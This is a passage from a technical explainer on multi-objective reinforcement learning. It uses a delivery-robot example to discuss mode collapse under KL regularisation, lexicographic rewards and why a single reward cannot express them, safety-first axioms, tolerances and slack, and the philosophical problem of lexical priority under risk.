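Without a regulariser, any w between 0 and 0.05 selected the garden. With one, the damage penalty must be large enough to outweigh the regulariser but small enough for the delivery reward to outweigh it, and these requirements can conflict. If the reference model took the cellar on 9% of trips and the garden on 1%, the garden would be the most likely route only for w between about 2.25β and 0.05 − 2.2β. Once β exceeds about 0.011, no w works.

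GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, give the general condition. Two options are equally likely at the optimum when

R(y₂) − R(y₁) = β ln[π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)]

They tested the formula on a simulated choice among 100 options. One of the two good options had a reward of 1 and a reference probability of about 0.26%, while the other had a reward of 0.75 and a reference probability of about 1.7%. The formula predicts that the preference switches at β ≈ 0.132, and in the simulation it switched between 0.15 and 0.10.

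The logarithm can be large for long texts. Suppose two correct answers each have 200 tokens (the pieces of text that a language model generates one at a time), and the reference model gives each token of the better answer half the probability of the corresponding token in the other. The ratio of the two answers' probabilities is then 2²⁰⁰, whose logarithm is about 139. Even at β = 0.001, the better answer needs an extra reward of about 0.14 to become as likely as the other, so a secondary reward of 0.01 for clarity would still leave it far less likely.

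### Variety among equally rewarded answers

Many ties of this kind arise when language models are trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A program gives each answer 1 if it is correct and 0 if not, so all correct answers to a question tie. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) built a benchmark of tasks with several correct solutions, ranging from code evaluation to constrained planning, and counted solutions as different only if they differed in more than wording. Training substantially reduced the variety of correct solutions in models of three sizes. On one graph-colouring problem with six valid answers, the model became more accurate, but its correct outputs concentrated on one of the six.

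That work used GRPO, a common training method that compares several sampled answers to each question, and a variant called Dr.GRPO. Dymetman notes that some researchers, including those who proposed Dr.GRPO, recommend dropping the reference penalty. Losses under these methods therefore don't all come from the penalty, and some may come from the unregularised dynamics that drive the delivery robot towards one of two tied routes.

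This loss of diversity also appears in mathematics, where correct solutions can differ even though their final answers agree. *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026) compared correct solutions from a small Qwen 2.5 model before and after GRPO. An embedding-based diversity score fell on all six benchmarks, by about 27% to 50%. The comparison includes only problems with at least two correct responses, so the before and after averages may cover somewhat different problems.

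Other training stages besides reinforcement learning also reduce diversity. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) followed several models through successive stages. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, reinforcement learning removed 37% of one model's original diversity, the largest loss from any single stage except supervised fine-tuning on example answers. Direct preference optimisation, which is derived from the formula for G and trains on pairs of better and worse answers, sometimes increased diversity slightly.

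In preference training, the answers may not tie in the first place. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) attributes part of the loss of variety there to annotators who favour familiar, typical text. A reward learned from their choices would score unusual answers lower, so an optimiser that avoided those answers would be following its reward.

### Is the collapse built into the objective?

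GX-Chen and colleagues call a policy multimodal if all high-reward answers have high probability. They argue that regularised training often fails to produce such a policy, even with perfect optimisation, and they identify two reasons.

If rewards differ slightly, a small KL penalty coefficient β magnifies the difference. Suppose two answers have equal reference probabilities and their rewards differ by 0.1. With β = 0.001, reportedly a common setting, the better answer is exp(100), or about 10⁴³, times as likely as the other. The same happens with an entropy bonus. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) claims that KL and entropy terms prevent mode collapse, but its proof shows only that every action keeps some probability above zero, which could be as small as 10⁻⁴³.

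If answers have equal rewards, the optimum keeps the reference model's ratio between them, and lowering β doesn't change that ratio. In this case, the objective preserves any existing imbalance but doesn't create one. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) describes the same formula as preserving the base policy while tilting it towards reward, which is a more natural description when correct answers tie. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) considers a single choice among several equally good actions. Without a KL term, both GRPO and a basic policy-gradient method eventually settle on one action. With the term, the basic method keeps the starting proportions among the best actions.

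When correct answers earn exactly equal rewards and the trained model's answers vary less among them than the reference model's do, the ideal optimum can't be the cause. In their main language-model test, for example, GX-Chen and colleagues asked a 3-billion-parameter model to pick 1 or 2 at random and rewarded either answer equally. With ordinary regularisation, all but one run collapsed to a single answer across a range of β. Most settled on 1, which the starting model already favoured. The runs that ended at 2 reversed that preference, which the optimum never does under equal rewards, so training noise or incomplete optimisation must account for at least those runs.

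Another explanation, from Dymetman, is that the model may be unable to represent the ideal optimum. His example uses sequences of three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2, and counts a sequence as correct if its first and last symbols match, which gives nine correct sequences. The trained model chooses the last symbol based only on the middle one, so it can't reproduce the reference model's distribution over all nine. At β = 0.2 it put 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222, and at β = 0.1 it put 97% on 000 alone.

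The model's limits explain only part of this collapse. If such a model is always correct, the middle symbol must determine both the first and the last, so the model can produce at most three sequences. But it could spread its probability over 000, 111 and 222, which would be just as correct as producing only 000 and closer to the reference model. The spread therefore scores better on the objective, and the collapse from three sequences to one is a failure of gradient training. Dymetman reports a similar failure in a model without these limits, where starting training from a solution for a moderate β substantially reduced the collapse.

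Other researchers blame the direction of the divergence. KL divergence isn't symmetric, and the usual form, reverse KL, penalises a policy only slightly for neglecting some of the target's likely answers. In *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025) instead train towards the reference model with its incorrect answers filtered out, using divergences that penalise such neglect more heavily. On a benchmark of computer-checked proofs, their method covered more problems than any of the earlier methods they compared. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) also treats the divergence as an important but overlooked factor in the loss of variety.

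GX-Chen and colleagues disagree that the direction of the divergence is decisive, but the two groups are partly discussing different changes. GX-Chen's group reverses the divergence in the penalty and finds that tied answers still keep their reference proportions. Kruszewski's group changes how training approaches a target that has those same proportions. If training reached its target, both methods would send the delivery robot through the hall on 91% of trips. A better divergence can prevent additional losses, but it doesn't correct the reference model's biases.

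Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, link the collapse to continued training on problems the model can already solve. They measure pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. A problem with a success rate of one in eight already has a pass@64 of 99.98%, so further training on it hardly improves pass@64 but still concentrates the model on the solutions it happens to sample. They add that a fall in average pass@k doesn't prove that the model gained no new abilities. Pass@k also doesn't directly measure how training breaks ties, since a model that always gives the same correct answer scores 100%.

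### Changing the reward to keep more answers

GX-Chen and colleagues' remedy, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), cancels the reference model's preference. It takes every answer whose reward reaches a threshold and replaces that reward with

R(z) + β ln[π_ref(z)/π_ref(y)]

where z is the good answer that the reference model finds most likely. All good answers then have equal probability at the optimum. For the delivery robot with β = 0.01, the garden receives about 0.023 extra and the trips split evenly.

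In the task of choosing 1 or 2, many runs with MARA learned to give both answers almost equally often. The results on larger tasks were weaker. After training on chat data, a 1.7-billion-parameter model gave 4.14 or 4.62 distinct kinds of answer in ten attempts, depending on the direction of the penalty, compared with 3.88 for the same algorithm without MARA. The standard errors were about 0.25, so only the larger gain is clear. Semantic diversity hardly changed. In a drug-design task, MARA raised the number of high-reward molecules from 6,569 to 6,834. In a related task, however, it found fewer than the baseline at one setting (5,353 compared with 5,544).

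*Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* stores one verified example of each distinct solution and trains on them all equally. This improved accuracy and variety in all five of its task domains. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the collapse to the expected-return objective and divides each outcome's reward by its current probability, which makes outcomes appear in proportion to their rewards. That suits rewards of 0 and 1, but if the delivery robot treated each route's delivery chance as its reward, it would take the cellar, the worst route for delivery, on 32% of trips.

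Equal coverage can also conflict with a secondary objective. With a damage penalty of w = 0.01, the garden's reward is 0.94 and the hall's is 0.92. MARA with a threshold of 0.91 would make the two routes equally likely again at any β, removing the preference the designer had added.

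## Can a single reward express a lexicographic order?

A single reward can often have the same best policy as a lexicographic order, but it can almost never rank all policies the same way. If the delivery robot loses 0.01 of reward per unit of damage, the garden becomes its best route, as it is under the lexicographic order. But the combined reward also favours giving up a little delivery for much less damage, which the lexicographic order never does.

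### Too many gaps for the number line

In 1954 the economist Gérard Debreu showed that no function can give every point in the plane a score so that lexicographically better points always score higher. For any x, the point (x, 1) is better than (x, 0), so there is a gap between their scores. For any larger x, both points are better than these two, so the gap between their scores lies higher on the number line. The gaps for different values of x therefore never overlap. Each gap contains at least one fraction, so there would have to be at least as many fractions as values of x. That is impossible, because one can list all the fractions in a sequence but not all the real numbers.

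The argument holds for any function, even a discontinuous one. As Shakerinava and colleagues note, a square has as many points as a line, so the obstacle is the order of the points, not their number.

Debreu's argument does not apply to small problems. Scores of 3, 2 and 1 for the garden, hall and cellar reproduce the robot's ranking of its three routes. But if the robot can choose at random, it can reach any delivery chance between 0.90 and 0.95 by mixing the cellar with either the garden or the hall. At each chance in between, mixing with the garden does less damage than mixing with the hall. The argument then applies, and no score of any kind can put all the robot's policies in lexicographic order.

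### Preferences without continuity

Expected utility theory explains which property of preferences a ranking lacks. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences among lotteries can be represented by the expected value of a single number, called utility, exactly when they meet four conditions:

- Completeness: any two lotteries are comparable.
- Transitivity: if p is at least as good as q, and q is at least as good as r, then p is at least as good as r.
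- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, doesn't change which is better.
- Continuity: if p is better than q, and q is better than r, some mixture of p and r is exactly as good as q.

A lexicographic order meets the first three but usually not the fourth, continuity. The robot ranks the garden above the hall and the hall above the cellar, so continuity requires some mixture of the garden and the cellar to be as good as the hall. Any mixture that includes the cellar is worse than the hall because it delivers less often. Without the cellar, the mixture is just the garden, which is better than the hall. So no mixture is exactly as good as the hall.

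Also in 1954, Melvin Hausner showed that without continuity, preferences that meet the other three conditions still have utilities, but each utility is a list of numbers, and lotteries are compared lexicographically by their expected lists. With finitely many outcomes the list is finite, and if continuity holds, one number is enough. So a designer who accepts the first three conditions, but has preferences that no single-number utility can represent, must have a lexicographic order of some kind.

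Hausner's utilities can be changed in more ways than ordinary ones without changing the order. Any multiple of the first entry can be added to the second, because the second entry matters only when the first entries tie. The robot's secondary objective could be "minus damage" or "minus damage plus 1,000 times the delivery chance", and the ranking would be the same. In a weighted sum, this change would greatly increase the importance of delivery.

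### One reward for the whole order of policies

A reward function is more restricted than Debreu's arbitrary score because it ranks policies by their expected return. Skalse and Abate ask when a single reward that depends only on the current state and action can reproduce a rule for combining several objectives. They require the reward to rank all policies as the rule does, since training may stop before it reaches the best one.

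Skalse and Abate's first theorem covers rules that use only a policy's returns on the separate objectives. If any single reward reproduces such a rule, then a weighted sum of the original rewards does too. The rule treats policies with equal returns on all the objectives as equal, so the single reward must also give them equal returns. Every return is linear in a policy's visit counts, and a linear function that stays constant whenever several others do is a weighted sum of those others, up to a constant. Skalse and Abate compare this with a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, in which a group's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities.

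Their second corollary proves that no single reward can reproduce a lexicographic order except in degenerate cases. Suppose some reward reproduced the robot's ranking. It would never reverse a strict preference about delivery, so it and the delivery reward would be unhackable over all random policies. Neither is trivial, so by the theorem on hackable pairs they would have to be equivalent. They aren't, because the delivery reward ties the hall with the garden, while the robot's ranking puts one above the other.

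The failure is also easy to see in numbers. Let the reward be delivery minus w times damage, and compare the hall with a policy that takes the cellar on a share c of trips and the garden on the rest. The second policy delivers 0.05c less often and causes 2 + c fewer units of damage. The ranking prefers the hall, but the combined reward agrees only if

w < 0.05c / (2 + c)

With c = 1%, w must be below about 0.00025. The limit shrinks as c shrinks, and no positive w stays below it for every c. Setting w to zero doesn't help, because the hall and the garden then tie.

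In the degenerate cases, the lower objectives never break a tie. Each is constant over all policies, ranks them in the same order as the highest-priority non-constant objective, or ranks them in the reverse order. Skalse and Abate prove similar results for other rules, including one that improves a first objective up to a threshold and then maximises a second. They leave open how much a designer could lose by approximating such a rule with a single reward.

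### Putting safety first

Shakerinava and colleagues identify a simple preference that requires a designer to use two numbers. Their Safety First axiom assumes an outcome so bad that any chance of it, however small, makes a lottery worse than every safe lottery. This violates continuity for the same reason as the robot's ranking. If p and q are safe lotteries and p is better than q, mixing any chance of the bad outcome into p makes it worse than q.

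No finite penalty satisfies the axiom. If safe outcomes are worth between 0 and 1 and the disaster is worth −1,000,000, an agent will still accept a one-in-two-million chance of disaster to improve a safe outcome from 0 to 1. A larger penalty lowers the risk of disaster the agent will accept, but never to zero.

If the other conditions still hold, and continuity still holds for safe lotteries, each outcome's utility is a pair of numbers. A safe outcome with ordinary utility u has the pair (0, u), and the disaster has (−1, 0). The first entry of a lottery's expected utility is therefore minus the probability of disaster.

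For sequences of events, the paper adds a memorylessness axiom: past events don't affect preferences about the future, except that some events end the run. Let e be an event that doesn't end the run and τ whatever follows it. The utility then has the recursive form

u(e, τ) = (u₁(τ), (1 + u₁(τ)) r(e) + γ(e) u₂(τ))

Here r(e) is the event's reward and γ(e) is a positive multiplier that works like a discount factor. The term 1 + u₁(τ) is the probability that the rest of the run is safe. Suppose an event has a reward of 10, and the next event is a disaster with probability 0.1 and otherwise a safe ending worth 5. Without discounting, the future has utility (−0.1, 4.5), and the whole sequence has

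(−0.1, 0.9 × 10 + 4.5) = (−0.1, 13.5)

The 13.5 is 90% of 15, the total reward on a safe run. Rewards earned before a disaster don't count, so an agent can't make up for a dangerous run by collecting a lot of reward early on.

The best policies are no more complicated without continuity. A finite lexicographic problem still has a policy that is best from every starting state, never randomises, and bases its choices only on the current state (a stationary policy). Shakerinava and colleagues prove this by eliminating actions one objective at a time.

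A constrained problem may have no such policy. Suppose a robot must keep its expected damage at or below 1. From depot B, it can take a harmless route or one that causes 2 units of damage but delivers more often. If half its trips start at depot A, where they cause no damage, the robot can always take the damaging route from B. If all its trips start at B, it can take that route only half the time. Its best behaviour at B therefore depends on how often it starts at A. A ranking would lead to the same choice at B in both cases. Shakerinava and colleagues attribute the difference to independence, which constraints violate and lexicographic orders don't.

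The theorem assumes that every multiplier is below 1, but under Safety First the multiplier on the first entry is 1, so the theorem doesn't directly apply. The conclusion still holds if the second entry is discounted, because a robot that never lowers its best possible chance of staying safe achieves that chance. The assumption matters more when the primary objective is to reach something. Suppose a maze robot first maximises its chance of ever escaping, without discounting, and then minimises the discounted cost of moving. It can always do better by waiting one more step before it leaves, but if it waits forever it never escapes, so this ranking has no best policy.

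### How small the second weight must be

If the designer needs only the best policy and not the whole order, a weighted sum often works. A finite MDP has finitely many deterministic policies. Among those that do worse than the best on the primary objective, one comes closest, so there is a smallest loss, δ. If D is the largest difference between any two policies on the secondary objective, then any positive weight

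w < δ / D

on the secondary objective selects the same policies as the ranking. Leaving the best primary return costs at least δ and gains at most wD, which is less. Random policies can't do better, because their returns are averages of the deterministic ones.

This condition is sufficient but often stricter than necessary. For the three routes, it allows only weights below 0.05/3, or 1/60, although any weight between 0 and 0.05 selects the garden. The table also shows the effect of adding a fourth route, through a courtyard, with a delivery chance of 0.949 and no damage.

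| Weight on damage | Order of the three original routes | Best of the four routes |
|---|---|---|
| Between 0 and 0.001 | Garden, hall, cellar | Garden |
| Between 0.001 and 1/60 | Garden, hall, cellar | Courtyard |
| Between 1/60 and 0.05 | Garden, cellar, hall | Courtyard |
| Above 0.05 | Cellar, garden, hall | Courtyard |

The new route reduces the range of safe weights by a factor of 50 but leaves the ranked optimum unchanged. A designer who tested w = 0.01 in the old building would have seen it work. The safe weight depends on the closest competitor, and a designer may not know every competitor in advance. Shakerinava and colleagues concede that a simpler single reward may suffice when the environment is known and fixed. They argue for ranked rewards because the specification stays the same when the environment changes.

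That is an advantage only if the designer wants the ranking. The designer who values a delivery at 50 units of damage would score the courtyard at 47.45 and the garden at 46.5, so the weighted reward led to the right choice for this designer.

An extremely small weight keeps the secondary objective from overriding small differences in the primary one, but it also makes the secondary objective hard to learn. With w = 0.02, the garden's expected reward is 0.04 higher than the hall's. Because deliveries succeed or fail at random, a robot would need about 240 trips on each route for that difference to be twice its standard error, even if damage never varied. With w = 0.0005, it would need about 380,000 trips on each route.

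When the weight w is too large, the weighted optimum can do worse than the ranked optimum on the primary objective, but never on the secondary one. If safety is the primary objective, a badly chosen weight therefore never makes the system too cautious. The loss on the primary objective is at most wD, so a designer who can tolerate a known loss of safety doesn't need to know δ.

In some continuous problems, no positive weight gives the exact ranked optimum. Suppose the robot chooses a number x, with −x² as its primary objective and x as its secondary one. The primary objective has a unique maximum at x = 0, so the ranking selects 0. The weighted objective is

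−x² + wx

Suppose the primary objective is −x² and the secondary objective is x. The lexicographic solution is x = 0, because only that point maximizes the primary objective. The weighted sum −x² + wx has slope w − 2x, so it is largest at x = w/2. Every positive weight w therefore moves the solution away from 0 and lowers the primary objective by w²/4. A weight of 0.01 gives x = 0.005 and a loss of 0.000025, which may be acceptable, but the solution still differs from the lexicographic one.

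This happens because −x² is flat at its maximum, so a small change in x near 0 barely lowers it. If the primary objective were −|x|, moving away from 0 would reduce it by 1 per unit, and any weight below 1 would make the optimal x exactly 0. The robot's random mixtures of routes also form a continuous set, but safe weights exist for them because returns change in proportion to the mixture.

### Ranked goals in temporal logic

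In *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Lexicographic Omega-Regular Objectives*, Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2021) turn a ranked list of goals into one reward and state how large its weights must be. Their goals are conditions on endless runs, such as "never enter a dangerous field" or "keep returning to the charger". They compare policies by the probability of meeting each goal, in ranked order.

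For each goal, an automaton follows the run and marks certain steps as progress. A run meets the goal if it contains infinitely many such steps. The reduction adds a memory of which goals have made progress recently, and an action that cashes in this progress and clears the memory. After each cash-in, the run continues with probability ζ. Otherwise it ends and pays the sum of the weights of the goals cashed in. A policy that keeps meeting the same goals forever will eventually receive their combined weight, so the expected reward is close to

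f₁p₁ + f₂p₂ + … + f_k p_k

where pᵢ is the probability of meeting goal i and fᵢ is its weight. It isn't exact because a run can end early. A robot might be paid for avoiding danger just before it would have entered a dangerous field. Hahn and colleagues bound this error in each probability by (1 − ζ)E, where E is the largest expected number of cash-ins before a policy settles into its final pattern. They point out that ranking these approximate probabilities directly would fail, since the slightest error in the first would outweigh any real difference in the others.

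A weighted sum can tolerate the error if the parameters meet two conditions. Let p_min be the smallest non-zero difference between two policies' probabilities of meeting the same goal, counting only deterministic policies that use the current state and memory. With the last weight set to 1, the conditions are

fᵢ ≥ (1 + 1/p_min) fᵢ₊₁ and (f₁ + … + f_k)(1 − ζ)E < p_min

The first ensures that a gain of p_min on one goal outweighs a complete loss on all lower-priority goals. The second keeps the total error below the smallest possible difference in the weighted sum. For three goals with p_min = 0.25, weights of 25, 5 and 1 are enough. If E = 10, ζ must then exceed about 0.9992. With p_min = 0.001, the first weight rises to about a million and ζ must be within about 10⁻¹⁰ of 1.

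Q-learning also needs a discount factor, which should be much closer to 1 than ζ is. Hahn and colleagues suggest 1 − (1 − ζ)², for example. With p_min = 0.001, this would be within 10⁻²⁰ of 1, too close for standard 64-bit numbers to represent. So although a suitable reward always exists in a finite problem, a learner may be unable to use it.

In their experiments, a robot moves around a 4 × 7 grid, and each move takes it one or two steps with equal probability where there is room. Its goals include repeatedly returning to either of two pairs of target fields, avoiding danger, and reaching a charger. The first two rows below are learned results, and the last comes from the analysis in Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2023), *Multi-objective ω-Regular Reinforcement Learning*. The approach in that paper also allows some goals to share a rank and be combined using weights.

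| Priorities | Targets | No danger | Charger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets, then danger, then charger | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Danger, then targets, then charger | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Targets first, the other two equal | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

Under the first ranking, the robot gives up a 75-point gain in its chance of reaching the charger to keep a 25-point advantage in avoiding danger, but with equal weights it makes the opposite choice.

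The learned policies were correct even though the parameters did not meet the conditions, so the conditions are stricter than this problem needed. For the first ranking, the weights were 400, 20 and 1, and ζ was only 0.9. Since p_min is at most 0.25 here, the second condition would require E below about 0.006, but a robot can easily cash in once before it settles. The experiments don't tell a designer how to choose weights in an unknown environment, though, because the researchers tuned the parameters by hand and checked the learned policies against a known model.

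Sometimes a single reward can only approach the lexicographic optimum. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) ranks a temporal-logic goal first and long-run average reward second. In its setting, the best achievable probability of meeting the goal is either 0 or 1, and the paper proves that one combined reward can bring the average within any chosen ε of the lexicographic optimum. For example, suppose a robot must keep returning to its charger but earns reward only elsewhere. If its visits become rarer and rarer, they don't lower the long-run average. Any fixed schedule lowers it a little, and a less frequent one lowers it less, so fixed schedules can only approach the optimum.

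## What happens to lower-ranked objectives when exact ties are rare?

Under a strict lexicographic order, a lower-ranked objective affects the choice only when all the higher ones tie exactly. When values are estimated or can vary continuously, exact ties almost never occur, so the lower-ranked objective has almost no effect. A designer can restore its influence by treating nearly equal values as tied, but every way of doing this has drawbacks.

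Suppose the delivery robot doesn't know that 95% of parcels arrive whether it takes the hall or the garden, so it tries each route 1,000 times. The number of deliveries on each route varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about 7, and the two counts match only about 4% of the time. When they match, the robot chooses the garden because it causes less damage. Otherwise, each route is equally likely to look better, so the robot settles on the more damaging hall about 48% of the time. If it had no secondary objective and broke ties with a coin toss, it would choose the hall 50% of the time.

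More data makes the problem slightly worse, because exact ties become rarer. After 100,000 trips on each route, the counts match only about 0.4% of the time. The estimates are more accurate, but under a strict order, any remaining difference still decides the choice.

Knowing the true delivery chances solves the problem only if they are exactly equal. If the hall's were 0.9500001 and the garden's 0.95, a strict order would rank the hall first for one extra parcel in ten million trips. Exact ties usually come from the structure of a task, as when every correct answer earns a reward of exactly 1.

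### Tolerances and thresholds

The obvious repair is a tolerance, such as treating two delivery chances as tied if they differ by at most 0.01. Suppose the hall's true chance is 0.955 and the robot can now use a bridge, with a delivery chance of 0.961 and expected damage of 10. The garden still has a chance of 0.950 and damage of 1.

The garden ties with the hall on delivery and beats it on damage. The hall ties with the bridge on delivery and beats it on damage. But the bridge beats the garden on delivery, because their delivery chances differ by 0.011. The preferences form a cycle, so no route is best. A program that compares two routes and then compares the winner with the third can end with any of the three, depending on which pair it compares first.

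Measuring the tolerance from the best available value avoids cycles. The robot considers every route within 0.01 of the best delivery chance and takes the least damaging one. Before the bridge opens, the cutoff is 0.945 and the robot takes the garden. The bridge raises the cutoff to 0.951, which excludes the garden, so the robot takes the hall. So the bridge changes the robot's choice between two older routes even though the robot never uses it.

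A fixed threshold doesn't have this problem. If the designer counts all delivery chances of at least 0.94 as equal, the robot takes the garden with or without the bridge. But, as with a constraint, the designer has to know roughly what chances are attainable. A threshold of 0.97 leaves the order strict because no route reaches it, and one of 0.90 admits the cellar.

| Rule | Choice without the bridge | Choice with the bridge |
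|---|---|---|
| Strict order | Hall | Bridge |
| Tolerance of 0.01 between pairs | Garden | No best route |
| Tolerance of 0.01 from the best | Garden | Hall |
| Threshold of 0.94 | Garden | Garden |
| Threshold of 0.97 | Hall | Bridge |
| Threshold of 0.90 | Cellar | Cellar |

Both a tolerance below the best estimate and a well-placed threshold reduce the effect of noise. If the hall and the garden truly tie at 0.95, a robot with a tolerance of 0.01 wrongly picks the hall about 14% of the time after 1,000 trips on each route, and less than 0.1% of the time after 10,000. With a threshold of 0.94, the error rate after 1,000 trips is about 6.5%, because the robot rejects the garden only if the garden's own estimate falls below the threshold.

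However, a tolerance also changes what the robot does when it knows the values exactly. With the original three routes and a tolerance of 0.01, a robot that can randomise takes the cellar on 20% of trips and the garden on the rest. This lowers its delivery chance to 0.94, the least the tolerance allows, and its expected damage to 0.8. The designer who values a delivery at 50 units of damage scores this policy at 46.2 and always using the garden at 46.5. The optimiser uses the whole tolerance to reduce damage, even though the designer may have meant it only to allow for errors.

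### Slack over many decisions

In a longer task, a designer may want to limit the total loss on the primary objective, but a planner chooses one action at a time. *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib, 2015) converts the limit on the total into a limit on each decision, η. The planner first finds the best achievable return on the primary objective from every state. In each state, it then keeps the actions that lose at most η compared with the best action, assuming that all later decisions are optimal. It optimises the secondary objective using only those actions.

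If every decision loses the full η, the total discounted loss is

η + γη + γ²η + … = η/(1 − γ)

Setting η = (1 − γ)δ keeps the total loss within the slack δ from every state, even if the planner gives up the full η at every step.

Wray and colleagues tested the method on road maps of parts of ten American cities. The simulated car could drive itself on main roads, but a person had to drive on the others. The planner minimised travel time first, with 10 seconds of slack, when the driver was alert, and fatigue first when the driver was tired. In a Boston example, it chose a more direct route for the alert driver and a longer route with more self-driving for the tired one.

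The limit on each decision can be very tight. With γ = 0.99, a total slack of 10 seconds allows each decision to lose only 0.1 seconds. Suppose that joining a main road at one junction would add 2 seconds to the journey but let the car drive itself the rest of the way. The planner rejects this option however much effort it would save the driver, even though it would use only a fifth of the total slack. As γ approaches 1, the limit on each decision shrinks to zero. Wray and colleagues note that a designer can relax the limit, but then the guarantee no longer holds. If each decision could lose the full 10 seconds, 20 decisions could add up to 200 seconds, ignoring discounting.

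In *Heuristic Search for SSPs with Lexicographic Preferences over Multiple Costs*, Miura, Wray and Zilberstein (2022) say that limits on single decisions exclude too many actions. They cite a 2015 result by Pineda, Wray and Zilberstein that the resulting policy can be arbitrarily worse than the best policy within the total slack. The junction example shows how this can happen, since the benefit of the rejected road can be arbitrarily large.

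The alternative is to apply the slack to the whole task. The solver finds the lowest possible primary cost, adds the slack, and uses the result as a limit while it minimises the secondary cost. The designer doesn't need to know the attainable cost in advance, and some policy always satisfies the limit. But, as with any constraint, the best policy may have to randomise. In an example from Miura and colleagues, the only alternative path costs more than the slack allows, so a deterministic policy can't use the slack. Finding the best deterministic policy is also NP-hard in general.

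Miura and colleagues compared the two approaches on simulated car racing, search and rescue, and route planning for a hybrid vehicle. They set the limit on each decision directly instead of deriving it from the total slack. In the rescue task, small changes in this limit caused sudden jumps in rescue time and fuel use, whereas changes in the total slack produced gradual trade-offs. On one racetrack, the planner with per-decision limits never gave up time to improve its other two objectives, although its results on those objectives were not much worse.

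With three objectives, extra slack on the first can make the third worse. The slack may allow a better result on the second objective, which then becomes a stricter limit when the solver optimises the third.

### When any risk of disaster comes first

Moral philosophers face a similar problem with ethical theories that give one consideration lexical priority over another, so that no amount of the lesser one can outweigh it. For example, many people think it is wrong to kill an innocent person to prevent mild headaches, however many headaches there are. In 2006 Frank Jackson and Michael Smith asked what such theories require when an action might cause the worse harm but probably won't. Huemer (2010) argues in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* that every possible answer has unacceptable consequences.

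If any risk of the worse harm takes priority, lesser considerations almost never matter, because nearly every action carries some risk. The Safety First axiom of Shakerinava and colleagues is a version of this rule. A robot whose first priority is to minimize the chance of killing someone will rarely find two routes with exactly equal chances, so it will rarely consider deliveries or damage. If the priority applies only when the harm is certain, it will almost never apply.

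A middle position gives priority only to risks above a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 1%, and two actions each carry an independent risk of 0.8%. Each action may be acceptable by itself, but together they carry a risk of about 1.6%, which is unacceptable. Huemer considers this paradoxical because each action is acceptable whether or not the agent performs the other.

The robot's designer would face the same difficulty. A risk of 0.8% per trip is below a threshold of 1%, but over 100 trips it gives a 55% chance of at least one disaster. So the designer must decide whether the threshold applies to a trip, a day or the robot's whole working life, and each choice can lead to a different policy.

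Defenders of lexical priority could apply the risk threshold to whole sequences of actions. Huemer objects that this would rule out almost any criminal justice system. If the forbidden act is punishing an innocent person, even a very cautious court system will almost certainly punish one over millions of trials. If the threshold instead applied to each juror's own decisions taken together, the standard of proof would depend on which earlier cases the jurors had decided.

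Another reply applies the threshold separately to each person at risk. In Huemer's counterexample, the threshold is 10% and a soldier can end a war in two ways. One has a 10.1% chance of killing a single innocent person. The other destroys one of ten cities, chosen at random, and kills a million people. The rule forbids the first option but allows the second, because no individual in the ten cities faces a risk above 10%.

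A third defence limits the prohibition to intentional harm, since people may be certain of their own intentions. Huemer replies that they may still be unsure whether the person they intend to harm is innocent. He proposes giving every consideration a finite weight and multiplying it by the probability that it applies. This handles risk consistently, but it replaces the ranking with a weighted sum.

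Martin Smith, in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, separates two problems that critics of lexical priority raise. One comes from giving the worse outcome an infinite penalty. Suppose three medicines can cure a fatal disease but have chances of 0.2, 0.01 and 0.00000001 of killing the patient. Any of these chances multiplied by an infinite penalty is infinite, so the medicines come out equally bad. Comparing lists of utilities avoids this problem because it ranks the medicine with the smallest chance of death first.

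The other problem remains, since the tiniest difference in the chance of death still outranks everything else. Smith proposes ignoring sufficiently small risks. He credits this idea and the use of lists to Chad Lee-Stronach, whose *Moral priorities under risk* (2018) argues that lexical priorities can give satisfactory guidance in risky situations. Ignoring small risks sets another threshold, so repeated risks are again a problem. Smith therefore measures these risks by how abnormal an outcome is instead of how probable it is. If a series of events is no more normal than its most normal member, small risks need not add up. But a designer would then need a measure of abnormality as well as probabilities.

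Smith also describes a way to represent the priority with a single finite number, if each extra headache matters less than the one before. Suppose the first headache has a penalty of 1, the second 0.5, the third 0.25 and so on. The total penalty for any number of headaches is then less than 2, so a death with a penalty of 1,000,000 is always worse. Any chance of death above two in a million also outweighs any number of headaches, while smaller chances can be worth taking. Smith points out a drawback, which is that this values some people's wellbeing less than others'. That might not matter to a designer whose secondary objective is to avoid damaging furniture.

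### Inferring a ranking from people's choices

Researchers can also estimate from people's choices how large a difference has to be before it matters. Hüyük, Zame and van der Schaar (2022), in *Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences*, do this with a method called LORI. Its data are pairs of options and a record of which option someone preferred. For options x and y, it models the probability that x is significantly better on reward i as

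Pᵢ(x better) = 1 / (1 + exp(−αᵢ[rᵢ(x) − rᵢ(y) − εᵢ]))

The threshold εᵢ is the difference at which this probability reaches one half, and αᵢ measures how consistent the choices are. The probability that y is better has the same form, and whatever remains is the probability of a tie. With two rewards, the overall probability that the person prefers x is

P₁(x better) + P₁(tie) × P₂(x better)

LORI finds the rewards and thresholds that make the recorded choices most likely. If the first threshold, ε₁, were zero, the probabilities that x is better and that y is better would add up to 1, so the probability of a tie would be zero and the second reward would have no effect.

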